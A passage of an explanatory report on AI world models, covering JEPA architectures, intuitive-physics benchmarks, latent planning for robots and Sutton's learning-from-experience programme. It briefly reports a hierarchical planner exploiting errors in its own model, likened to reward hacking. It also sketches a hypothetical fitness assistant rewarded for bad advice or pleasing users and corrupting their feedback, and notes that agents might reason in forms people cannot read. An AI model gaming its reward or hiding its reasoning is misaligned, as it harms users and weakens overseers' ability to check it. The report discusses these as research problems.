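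Models trained on random wandering learned much more accurate maps than models trained only on efficient routes, probably because wandering covers more of the ways to reach and leave a junction. On the same checks, the Othello network trained on random games did much better than one trained on championship games. A network can therefore learn a coherent world model from sequences alone, but good predictions on typical sequences don't prove that it has.

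These were small networks trained on only one subject. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) tested general language models on a new game with rules in plain English. The models won about 11% of their games. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the game, with access to its exact state, won about 79%. The researchers take this as a sign that predicting text gives a model no reliable way to keep track of a changing situation. They accept that probes find some knowledge of objects and space in language models, but note that nothing in the training forces this knowledge to be consistent.

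The comparison was uneven because the winning agents had the exact state and a great deal of practice, while the language models had only the rules. Its result also looks less typical now that GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra wrote a program there to predict how patrols would move, and that program is a world model, although it is code and Astra's weights did not change.

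### A small text model against one 660 times larger

There is also evidence that language models and vision models organise the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the direction for a word inside a text-only language model and rotated it into the internal space of a model that processes images. Adding the rotated direction to part of an image changed the object the second model reported there. A single rotation fitted on some words also worked for others.

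*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) examined which kind of training produces the closest match. A much narrower comparison was behind the claim, reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

The small model was a text JEPA with 109 million weights. The largest language model was Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights and dates from 2024. Neither had to answer questions or predict events. The researchers used 1,024 images with captions and compared each text model with DINOv2, a model that had learned from images alone:

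1. For each image, DINOv2 picks out the ten other images it represents most similarly.
2. The text model does the same with the captions.
3. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common.

| Text model | Weights | Training | Matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | Different descriptions of one image | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Next token | 1.54 |
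| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | Next token | 1.51 |
| Same small network | 109 million | Next token, on the JEPA's texts | 1.11 |
| Chance | | | 0.1 |

The small model did win, with less than a hundredth of the text, but it shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2. Its score is also an average of three training runs that excludes a fourth, which used a different setting for the spread penalty and reached only 1.21. Including that run lowers the average to 1.68.

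Balestriero and LeCun attribute the result to what each model learns to connect. Two people's descriptions of a dog on a beach share the scene but not the wording. The beginning and end of one sentence share both the scene and the author's style, so a model that predicts the next token will use part of its latent state to represent style. The fourth row of the table is the most convincing evidence because that network was the same size and was trained on the same texts.

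The comparison with Qwen is weaker because the JEPA, though trained only on text, learned from text that was partly generated from images. Its training data had three descriptions of each of 940 million web images, and an image-captioning model wrote two of the three. In a smaller run that used a text-only paraphrase instead, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) partly answers this objection. It trained a text JEPA of the same size on Wikipedia, and this model matched DINOv2 better than every language model tested, up to 284 billion weights. However, the method chooses its training pairs by how well the resulting model aligns, so it partly tunes the model to the measure.

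Even a perfect score would not show that a text model can predict what happens next. A model could know that a picture of a dog resembles a picture of a wolf without knowing where the dog will run. Balestriero and LeCun say that their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions. They also point out that the best model for matching captions would ignore the camera's viewpoint, because a caption can't determine it, but a world model that acts through a camera has to track it.

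### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them possible and impossible events. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible ones, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Researchers test world models in a similar way. They measure surprise as the gap between what a model predicted and what the video then showed, and check whether the gap is larger for impossible events.

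*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos that test whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. In the possible events, objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. The ball can roll straight on only if the brick is absent, and can turn suddenly only if it is present. A model that always favours straight paths will therefore get half the answers wrong.

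The table compares scores on the main part of this test with scores on the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

| System | How it judges a video | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Error in predicted latent states | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Error in predicted latent states | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Error in predicted compressed frames | 85.4% | 49.4% |
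| VideoMAEv2 | Error in predicted pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers a question about the video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Rate the video's plausibility | Not reported | 96.4% |

The first column of scores supports LeCun's view, since the JEPAs did far better than the model that predicted pixels, though these models also differed in size and training data. In the more realistic scenes, nearly all the advantage disappeared. V-JEPA 2 did best, but each model's figure is the best of several runs, usually about a dozen. On a separate set of videos on which V-JEPA 2 was tested only once, it scored 56.4%.

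In June 2026, Internò and colleagues reported 93.3% on IntPhys 2, using networks that had learned only from still images. Their method turns each frame into a point and tracks the path these points form over time. Physically plausible videos tend to give smooth paths, and impossible events make the paths jump or bend. Given a matched pair of videos, the method picks the one with the less regular path as impossible.

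This is close to the human score, but people and language models judged one video at a time, whereas this method compared two similar videos, given that exactly one was impossible. Internò and colleagues describe the link between smooth paths and physics as purely statistical and do not argue that their networks represent physics. A system can therefore do very well on the paired version of the test without a world model, so a high score on it is less informative than the benchmark's designers had hoped.

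Progress on single videos has been slower. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* trained classifiers on the latent states of video generators and encoders, which scored between about 55% and 68%. In November, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) used simple linear probes on a large version of V-JEPA 2 and got about 58%. About 98% of the time, similar probes correctly identified which of four visual styles a video had. Gemini 2.5 Flash's result is weak evidence about models such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4, because that model dates from early 2025 and scores on other visual puzzles have risen steeply since.

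Surprise, measured as prediction error, is also a crude measure. The error of the small JEPA in *LeWorldModel* (2026) was consistently higher when an object in a simple simulated scene jumped to a random place, but in a realistic video a passing cloud or a moving shadow can also raise it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that most tests average the error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, which makes it hard to tell whether the impossible event or something else raised it. The paper proposes marking where and when the violation is visible and measuring the error only there.

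## Planning and acting with a world model

A world model predicts the result of an action, but an agent still has to choose an action. One way is to try many actions inside the model and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Engineers have used this method, model-predictive control, since the 1970s, usually with equations they wrote by hand. Recent systems replace the equations with a model learned from video.

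### One plan, step by step

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a planner of this kind for a robot arm. A person supplies a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup in its new place, and the planner does the following:

1. It encodes the present camera image and the goal photograph as latent states.
2. It draws a set of random action sequences.
3. It uses the world model to predict the latent state that each sequence would lead to.
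4. It scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted state and the goal state.
5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the prediction and scoring for several rounds.
6. It sends only the first action to the arm, takes a new camera image, and starts again.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, the gripper's position along a table. The gripper is at 0 cm, the goal is at 10 cm, and the model predicts that the arm will move exactly as far as commanded. Each plan has two moves.

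| Round | Plan | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm, then 3 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 | 6 cm, then 1 cm | 7 cm | 3 cm |
| 1 | 4 cm, then 4 cm | 8 cm | 2 cm |
| 1 | −1 cm, then 2 cm | 1 cm | 9 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm, then 3 cm | 8 cm | 2 cm |
| 2 | 6 cm, then 4 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 4 cm, then 2 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm, then 4 cm | 9 cm | 1 cm |

The two best plans in the first round average a move of 5 cm followed by one of 2.5 cm, so the second round samples plans near those values. The two best in the second round average 5.5 cm followed by 4 cm. The arm then makes the first move of 5.5 cm. If it slips and moves only 4.4 cm, the next camera image shows this, and the next plan starts from 4.4 cm. An agent that replans often can therefore use a fairly rough model.

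In V-JEPA 2, an action consists of seven numbers that describe the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open, while a latent state has about 360,000 numbers. To choose each action, the planner compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds in total.

### LeCun's six modules

This loop is part of a six-module agent that LeCun (2022) proposed in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The last column of the table gives each module's state in the planning experiments described below.

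| Module | What it does | What it passes on | State in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for a task | Settings, to all the others | Missing; people do this job |
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | That state, to the world model | Built |
| World model | Predicts the results of imagined actions | Predicted states, to the cost module | Built, for short periods |
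| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | A single number, to the actor | Usually just the distance to a goal image |
| Actor | Proposes actions and improves them | Imagined actions, to the world model; the chosen one, to the body | Built |
| Short-term memory | Records states and their costs | Those records, to the world model and the cost module | A few recent images or movements |

The cost module has two parts, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). A fixed intrinsic cost measures the agent's "discomfort", and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. For a robot, a flat battery could be an intrinsic cost, and the critic would learn that moving far from the charger tends to lead to a flat battery. The experiments use a much simpler method, in which a photograph specifies the planner's goal but gives it no lasting objectives.

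Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module should be differentiable, so that gradients can pass back through it. The actor can then improve a plan directly instead of drawing more samples:

a ← a − η · ∂C/∂a

Here a is an action, C is the cost and η is the step size. This is the rule that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the actions change. In the example above, let C be the squared distance from the goal and η be 0.1. The plan of two 4 cm moves ends 2 cm short, so one update lengthens each move to 4.4 cm.

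The configurator is the least developed module. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes it as the key to handling many different tasks with one architecture. In the experiments, researchers pick the goal, decide how far ahead to plan, and often train a separate model for each task. They have therefore tested LeCun's design well for controlling movement, but have hardly tested whether it could lead to general intelligence.

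### A robot arm that plans from video

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from ordinary video. Meta's researchers then froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million weights, to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or the outcome. They tested the system in two laboratories not shown in the recordings.

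The arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo, a model that learned to imitate demonstrations. It picked up a cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The 65% is odd because moving a box requires grasping it first, and the arm managed that in only 25% of the grasping trials. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and each figure comes from only 20 trials.

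The researchers ran the same planning method with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that generating pictures wastes computation, at least for a planner that needs thousands of predictions before each move.

V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of human help, though. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For pick-and-place, they did the long-range planning themselves by supplying three photographs in order, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead.

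### Why long plans fail

When a planner looks further ahead, each prediction starts from the previous prediction instead of a camera image, so errors build up. Suppose each step adds a new error of 1 mm and enlarges the existing error by 20%. After T steps, the total in millimetres is:

error = (1.2^T − 1) / 0.2

This gives about 7 mm after five steps and 47 cm after 25. The number of possible plans grows even faster. With five options at each step, there are about 60 million billion plans of 24 steps.

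The distance to the goal can also mislead the planner. To move a cup to the left, a gripper that starts to the left of it must first move right to fetch it. If moving right makes the scene look less like the goal photograph, a planner that only looks for quick improvement will never fetch the cup.

Hierarchical planning breaks a task into large steps and each large step into smaller ones. Pascale Fung, a co-founder of LeCun's company AMI Labs, gave the example of a robot cleaning a room in a July 2026 talk, reported in Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The robot has to divide the request into subtasks and then into motor movements. If a planner divides 24 steps into four stages of six, with five options for each stage and each step, it compares only about 63,000 possibilities. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that the benefit comes from changing the unit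 of planning, not from predicting further ahead.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) added a second, slower world model to V-JEPA 2. Its actions are "macro-actions", each a list of four numbers that summarises a stretch of movement. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal photograph. The first predicted state then becomes the goal for the lower planner, which works out the individual movements.

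| System | How people specified the goal | Moved the cup | Moved the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, one level | One photograph | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels | One photograph | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Written instruction | 68% | 36% |
| Octo | One photograph | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are the important comparison because both systems use the same lower-level model. The upper-level model replaced the intermediate photographs that people had supplied in 2025. The comparison with π0.5, a general robot model trained on about 77 times as much data, is less direct because π0.5 had to work from words. The upper-level model learned from clips of at most four seconds, far shorter than the time it takes to clean a room.

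A second level doesn't always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added one to LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, and tested it on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. The original planner succeeded 94.0% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75. With the second level, the rates fell to 89.3%, 38.7% and 15.3%.

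The main problem was the upper planner, which chose macro-actions that exploited errors in its own model. The predicted final state was nearly perfect, but the lower planner could not use the intermediate states leading to it. When Caselli and colleagues gave the lower planner real intermediate states from recordings, it succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 steps. The upper planner's behavior is much like reward hacking, except that it happens during search instead of training. Keeping the search close to macro-actions from real recordings raised success to up to 64.0% at 50 steps and 32.7% at 75.

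*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own latent space. In a simulated maze, the upper levels retained a four-legged robot's position but largely dropped the positions of its legs, which change too fast to predict far ahead. The success rate was 18% with an ordinary planner, 73% with three levels and 63% with four. Three levels did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level.

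H-JEPA also had a problem that can arise when a model predicts latent states. On varied videos of real robots, its encoder kept the background, which is easy to predict, and discarded the arm. Planning performance was zero until Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, inferring the action from the states before and after it. They scored these plans against recordings and have not yet tested them on a moving robot.

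### Learning which actions to try

Another way to shorten the search is to start from good guesses. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a single network of about 17 million weights both to predict the results of actions and to propose actions like those in its training recordings. The planner draws its first candidates from these proposals and improves them by gradient descent.

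On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, such as hanging up a tool, success rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners to 89.7%, and planning was 32 times faster. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to 100 steps away on four tasks, success rose from 10.9% to only 46.2%. Better guesses evidently help a lot with awkward movements but leave much of the long-range problem unsolved.

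Much of LeWAM's success also comes from imitation rather than planning. On four tasks, it succeeded 86.7% of the time by carrying out its proposals without any search. Fu and colleagues turned planning off for their tests on real robots, where LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 35, and π0.5 in 26. These results show that the network can control a real robot, but they are no evidence that its world model helps it plan there. (Another paper from October, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), also calls its model LeWAM. It describes planning with that model as slow, and points out that the planner needs a stated goal.)

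*La-JEPA* (November 2026) reports stronger results in simulation. After training on 20 tasks, one version succeeded 95.2% of the time in clean scenes and 56.5% in randomised ones. Training on 50 tasks lowered its success rate on the original 20 to 49.9% in randomised scenes. A general system should benefit from training on more tasks, but this model may have had less capacity for each one because its size was fixed.

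### Correcting the model while planning

The world models described so far stay frozen while the agent acts. In the gripper example, the planner would notice after each move that the arm had fallen short, but would make the same mistake next time. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, June 2026), a method from New York University and AMI Labs, uses each mistake to correct the model before planning the next move.

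Let the gripper's model have one weight, w, which is the share of the commanded distance it expects the arm to cover. It starts at 1. The model predicted 5.5 cm and the arm moved 4.4 cm, so with the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent gives:

w ← 1 − 0.01 × 2 × (5.5 − 4.4) × 5.5 ≈ 0.88

The arm still has 5.6 cm to go. The corrected planner would command a move of about 6.4 cm, and the slipping arm would cover 5.1 cm of it. Without the correction, the arm would cover only 4.5 cm.

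AdaJEPA normally makes one such update per plan, using the five latest movements and changing only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. This adds at most 0.03 seconds. With little training data, updating raised the success rate at pushing a simulated block from 28.1% to 60.8%. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 43.5%. In mazes with new layouts, success rose from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when Wang and colleagues updated an earlier layer of the predictor instead. The method helped much less when they changed the colour of the block or its marker, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart.

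All these tests were run in simulation, and each episode started from the original weights. AdaJEPA therefore adapts to the current situation but doesn't accumulate experience, much like test-time training methods that discard their changes after each input. Resetting the weights avoids catastrophic forgetting, but an agent that had to work with a slippery arm every day would have to discover the problem again each time.

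### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta after about 12 years and launched AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, in January 2026. It reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes publishing research as part of the company's strategy. AMI researchers co-wrote H-JEPA and AdaJEPA. LeWAM lists no AMI affiliation, but its co-author Randall Balestriero lists one in H-JEPA. Leiphone credits Fung and LeCun's team with an open dataset, Action 100M.

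The company has said much less about what it will sell. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

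Leiphone's list of the team's achievements includes V-JEPA 2, which Meta released before AMI Labs existed. The hierarchical planner that moved cups and boxes also came largely from researchers at Meta. The best evidence that this approach works on real robots therefore predates AMI Labs or comes from outside it. H-JEPA and AdaJEPA have not yet controlled a physical robot.

### General models that control robots

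The main rival approach mostly avoids explicit search. A vision-language-action model such as π0.5 learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new general robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The task was narrow, but none of the planning systems above has done real factory work.

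Language models not designed specifically for robots can also control them to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Fung had argued in July that language models learn about the world second-hand, from text, and so cannot predict physical forces. Astra's score is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. However, the robot was simulated, and a household robot that failed 39% of the time would be useless.

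These percentages can't be compared directly with LeWAM's 89.7% because the tasks, robot bodies and training all differ. General models are ahead in practical work and can take instructions in words, while the planners do well with far less robot data but need a goal image. The pick-and-place test is a better comparison because it used the same kind of arm and the same objects, but its strongest general model, π0.5, dates from 2025. The two approaches could also be combined. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher-level planner could divide a long task into subgoals for LeWAM, and a general model that can interpret "clean the room" could plausibly be that planner.

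## Learning from an agent's own experience

In the robot-arm experiments, people recorded the training data, chose the goals and decided when learning would stop. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks a general agent has to do all this itself. In his view, intelligence comes from acting in the world over a lifetime and learning from what happens, not from text people have written.

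### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a twelve-step plan for the next five to ten years of work towards such an agent. At every moment the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and sends back an action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and must learn everything from these three signals.

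The plan has no separate training phase. Any learning or planning the agent does happens at every step of its life. By contrast, most of the computation spent on a language model with frozen weights goes into running it after release, when its weights no longer change, as Dwarkesh Patel notes in restating Sutton's case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

Sutton's agent has four parts. Perception summarises the past as a state, policies choose actions, value functions estimate future reward, and a transition model predicts the results of actions. LeCun's design has similar parts, but its designers fix some of the cost functions in advance, whereas Sutton's agent has to learn all four parts and keep learning them.

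The first of the twelve steps is deliberately small. It concerns a network with a single layer that makes predictions while the world slowly changes:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ · (y* − y) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight, y is the prediction and y* is the actual outcome. Unusually, each weight has its own step size, αᵢ. Suppose a delivery robot predicts how long it will wait for a lift. It is lunchtime and a corridor light is flickering, so both inputs are 1. The robot predicts 20 seconds and waits 30. If both step sizes are 0.1, each weight rises by 1, and the robot attributes the longer wait equally to the lunch hour and the light. If the step sizes are 0.19 for the lunch hour and 0.01 for the light, their weights rise by 1.9 and 0.1.

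Sutton's IDBD algorithm (1992) learns these step sizes. It raises a weight's step size when successive corrections to the weight go in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular optimisers such as Adam adapt step sizes by a rule of thumb that ignores the effect on the overall objective. A small step size also protects old knowledge, as the penalty on changing important weights does in elastic weight consolidation, but here the agent learns how strongly to protect each weight as it goes.

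### A world too big to store

Sutton bases his case for never-ending learning on the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed, then his student, presented at a 2023 seminar of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave (Amii, 2023). According to lecture slides from McGill University (2026), an agent also has time to follow only one path through the world and cannot remember everything it encounters.

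An agent with too little memory to represent its world fully can still do well by adapting. Suppose it can store only one number, its estimate of a train's delay, and the delay alternates between 2 minutes and 10 minutes every 90 days. The best fixed estimate is 6, which is always wrong by 4, giving an average squared error of 16. An agent that moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each day's delay is badly wrong just after each change but soon recovers, and its average squared error is about 2. An agent that could store both delays and a calendar of when each applies could stop learning. The hypothesis is that the real world always has more such patterns than the agent can store.

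Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, made this precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. Such an environment always has more capacity than the agent, however much memory the agent gains. They gave the agent a goal called interactivity, which in practice measures how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning. To achieve this goal, the agent has to seek out experiences that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

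In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the goal itself rewards continued learning. An agent that books train tickets has a different goal and might do very well with frozen weights and good notes. The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that an agent must keep adapting, but it doesn't show where the agent should store what it learns.

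The experiments also exposed a problem for Sutton's programme. Standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks did better as they grew, but they can represent only simple relationships.

### One cycle of OaK

The eleventh step of the Alberta Plan is the OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five stages by which the agent builds its own abstractions, and the Alberta Plan adds a continual process of removing some of them. Suppose the delivery robot works in an office building. It loses 1 point per second and 20 points each time it bumps into someone, and gains 100 points for each parcel it delivers.

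1. **Feature.** The robot combines signals from its camera into new features. One of them is high whenever the lift doors are open. It proves useful for predicting reward, so it ranks highly.
2. **Subtask.** The robot sets itself the problem of making this feature high. It gets a bonus for ending with the doors open, but the ordinary rewards still count. Cutting through a crowd takes 30 seconds and causes one bump, which costs 50 points. Going round takes 40 seconds and costs 40.
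3. **Option.** By trial and error, the robot learns to go round the crowd, press the button and wait, and to stop when the doors open.
4. **Model.** It learns what the option leads to. From the post room, it will be facing an open lift after about 40 seconds, at a cost of 40 points.
5. **Planning.** The robot chains this model with others. The lift, the ride and the upstairs corridor would cost 40 + 20 + 25 = 85 points, and the ramp would cost 130. It takes the lift.
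6. **Clear-out.** The lift breaks down for months, so its model no longer helps with any plan. The robot eventually deletes the model, option and subtask and gives the space to another feature, perhaps one for whether the ramp is clear.

If the robot makes ten movements a second, the trip by lift takes 850 movements, but the planner has to consider only three options. All the stages run continually and use each other's results. For example, once the robot can use the lift, "the parcel is on the right floor" might become a feature with its own, larger subtask.

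Options resemble the macro-actions in the two-level planner that moved cups and boxes. That planner learned its macro-actions from recordings, for a goal that a person had supplied, whereas an OaK agent would invent its own subtasks. Nobody has yet shown this working at large scale. When Sutton presented OaK in 2025, he considered some parts finished. Others could not be finished without networks that can learn continually, and for some he had many ideas but no specific proposal. Sutton and colleagues describe perception as perhaps the least understood part of their agent, and features such as the open lift doors depend on it.

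### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the same case for a wider audience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. He and Sutton argue that AI developers will soon have used most of the human data that can improve a strong model, and that this data does not contain new theorems or inventions. They conclude that agents should generate their own data, which can improve as the agents do. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

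"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that an agent should learn from one continuous stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, and accept a bad week if it led to a better year. The agent's rewards should be grounded, meaning that they measure the actual results of its actions. The reward for a cake recipe, for instance, could come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe. If rewards depend on an expert's judgement in advance, the agent can't learn to find anything better than the expert would recognise.

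Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A model trained on reasoning from a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond these ways of thinking by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same. The agent might reason in a form that people can't read, which they acknowledge could make it harder to interpret.

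| | Training with verifiable rewards | The era of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Separate questions | One stream over months or years |
| Reward | An automatic check of the answer | Measured consequences, such as exam results or heart rate |
| Reasoning | Usually starts from human language | Any form that works |
| Learning | Normally ends before release | Continues throughout the agent's life |

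The difference is partly one of degree, because Silver and Sutton see DeepSeek's reasoning models as a sign that the transition to learning from experience has begun. Since then, models that started from human text have solved problems that mathematicians could not. These results support Silver and Sutton's confidence in reinforcement learning, but they make it hard to believe that starting from human data limits what a model can discover.

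In June 2026 Sutton went further, arguing that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab...*. His argument is weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker can evaluate the outputs, than in subjects where the only check is to try something and wait.

### How much data a learner needs

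Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models are trained on. A child hears about two to seven million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

Children learn from seeing, touching and moving things as well as from words. But blind children learn to talk, so vision can't explain the whole difference.

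Some of the gap comes from how developers train models. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. On the competition's tests, many of which concern grammar, its first winners beat models trained on trillions of words. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that they could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the data. They trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, penalised large weights much more than usual, and combined the predictions of several models. The saving is substantial but tiny compared with a factor of 100,000, and it takes a lot of extra computation.

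The most common reply is that comparing models with children is unfair to the models, because a child starts with the results of evolution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* reports that he compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, rather than to animals that grow through experience.

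The analogy between evolution and pretraining is limited. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have passed on knowledge in nearly as much detail as pretraining stores. It must mostly have supplied a good way to learn, along with some useful instincts, and Sutton thinks AI lacks such a way to learn.

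But pretraining may also make a model good at learning. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people did. If a developer pays for pretraining once and the model then learns each new task quickly, the need for trillions of tokens is an expense rather than evidence of a missing ability. Learning from little data still matters where data is scarce, such as data on a firm's private methods.

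Public text is also running out. The Next Web cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers will have used the whole stock, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Many developers now add synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". He argues that nobody can synthesise other people's minds, that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself, and that people still have to decide what data to generate.

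The evidence on synthetic data is more favourable than Sutton's objection suggests. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers keep both. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Sutton is probably right that a model can't invent accurate data about how a particular customer will react, but his objection hardly applies to mathematics and code, where a program can discard the wrong answers.

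### Rewards that go wrong and experience that takes years

Learning from experience requires a reward, and a grounded measurement is not necessarily a good reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict.

Suppose a fitness assistant earns 1 point for every thousand steps its user takes and 1 point for every hour of sleep. If it wakes the user two hours early for a walk of 4,000 steps, it gains 4 points and loses 2, so it is rewarded for bad advice even though every measurement is accurate.

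Silver and Sutton propose a second level of learning, in which a network combines the measurements into a reward and the user's feedback adjusts how it combines them. After some complaints, an hour of sleep might be worth 3 points, and the early walk would then lose 2 points overall. They say people could often correct a bad reward this way, but accept that there is no guarantee. The method suits mistakes that users notice quickly and can undo. It would work badly for an assistant whose advice slowly damaged someone's knees. An agent that learned to please the user without improving their health could also corrupt the feedback.

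The other difficulty is time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at questions. If each attempt had been a month-long fitness programme, a single agent would have needed about 440,000 years. A company with a million users could collect as many months of experience in less than half a year, but it would have to pool the results, which is closer to periodic retraining than to one agent learning over its own lifetime. Pooling also wouldn't shorten a five-year drug trial. Silver and Sutton see this slowness as a possible safety benefit because it may put a "natural brake" on AI that improves itself, but it would also slow their own research programme.

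Gaining experience in the real world is slow, so developers usually train agents in simulators, where agents such as AlphaZero could play millions of games. Sutton proposes that agents learn more from each moment and plan with a learned model. This model is also a simulation, and far smaller than the world, but the agent can correct it whenever a prediction fails, which it can't do with a fixed simulator.

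Sutton accepts that present reinforcement learning methods are inadequate. Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of his 2025 interview with Patel, reports his view that they generalise poorly to new situations and often rely on representations that people designed. Karpathy is harsher in Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy*, where he calls reinforcement learning terrible but says everything else is much worse.

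### Oak Lab

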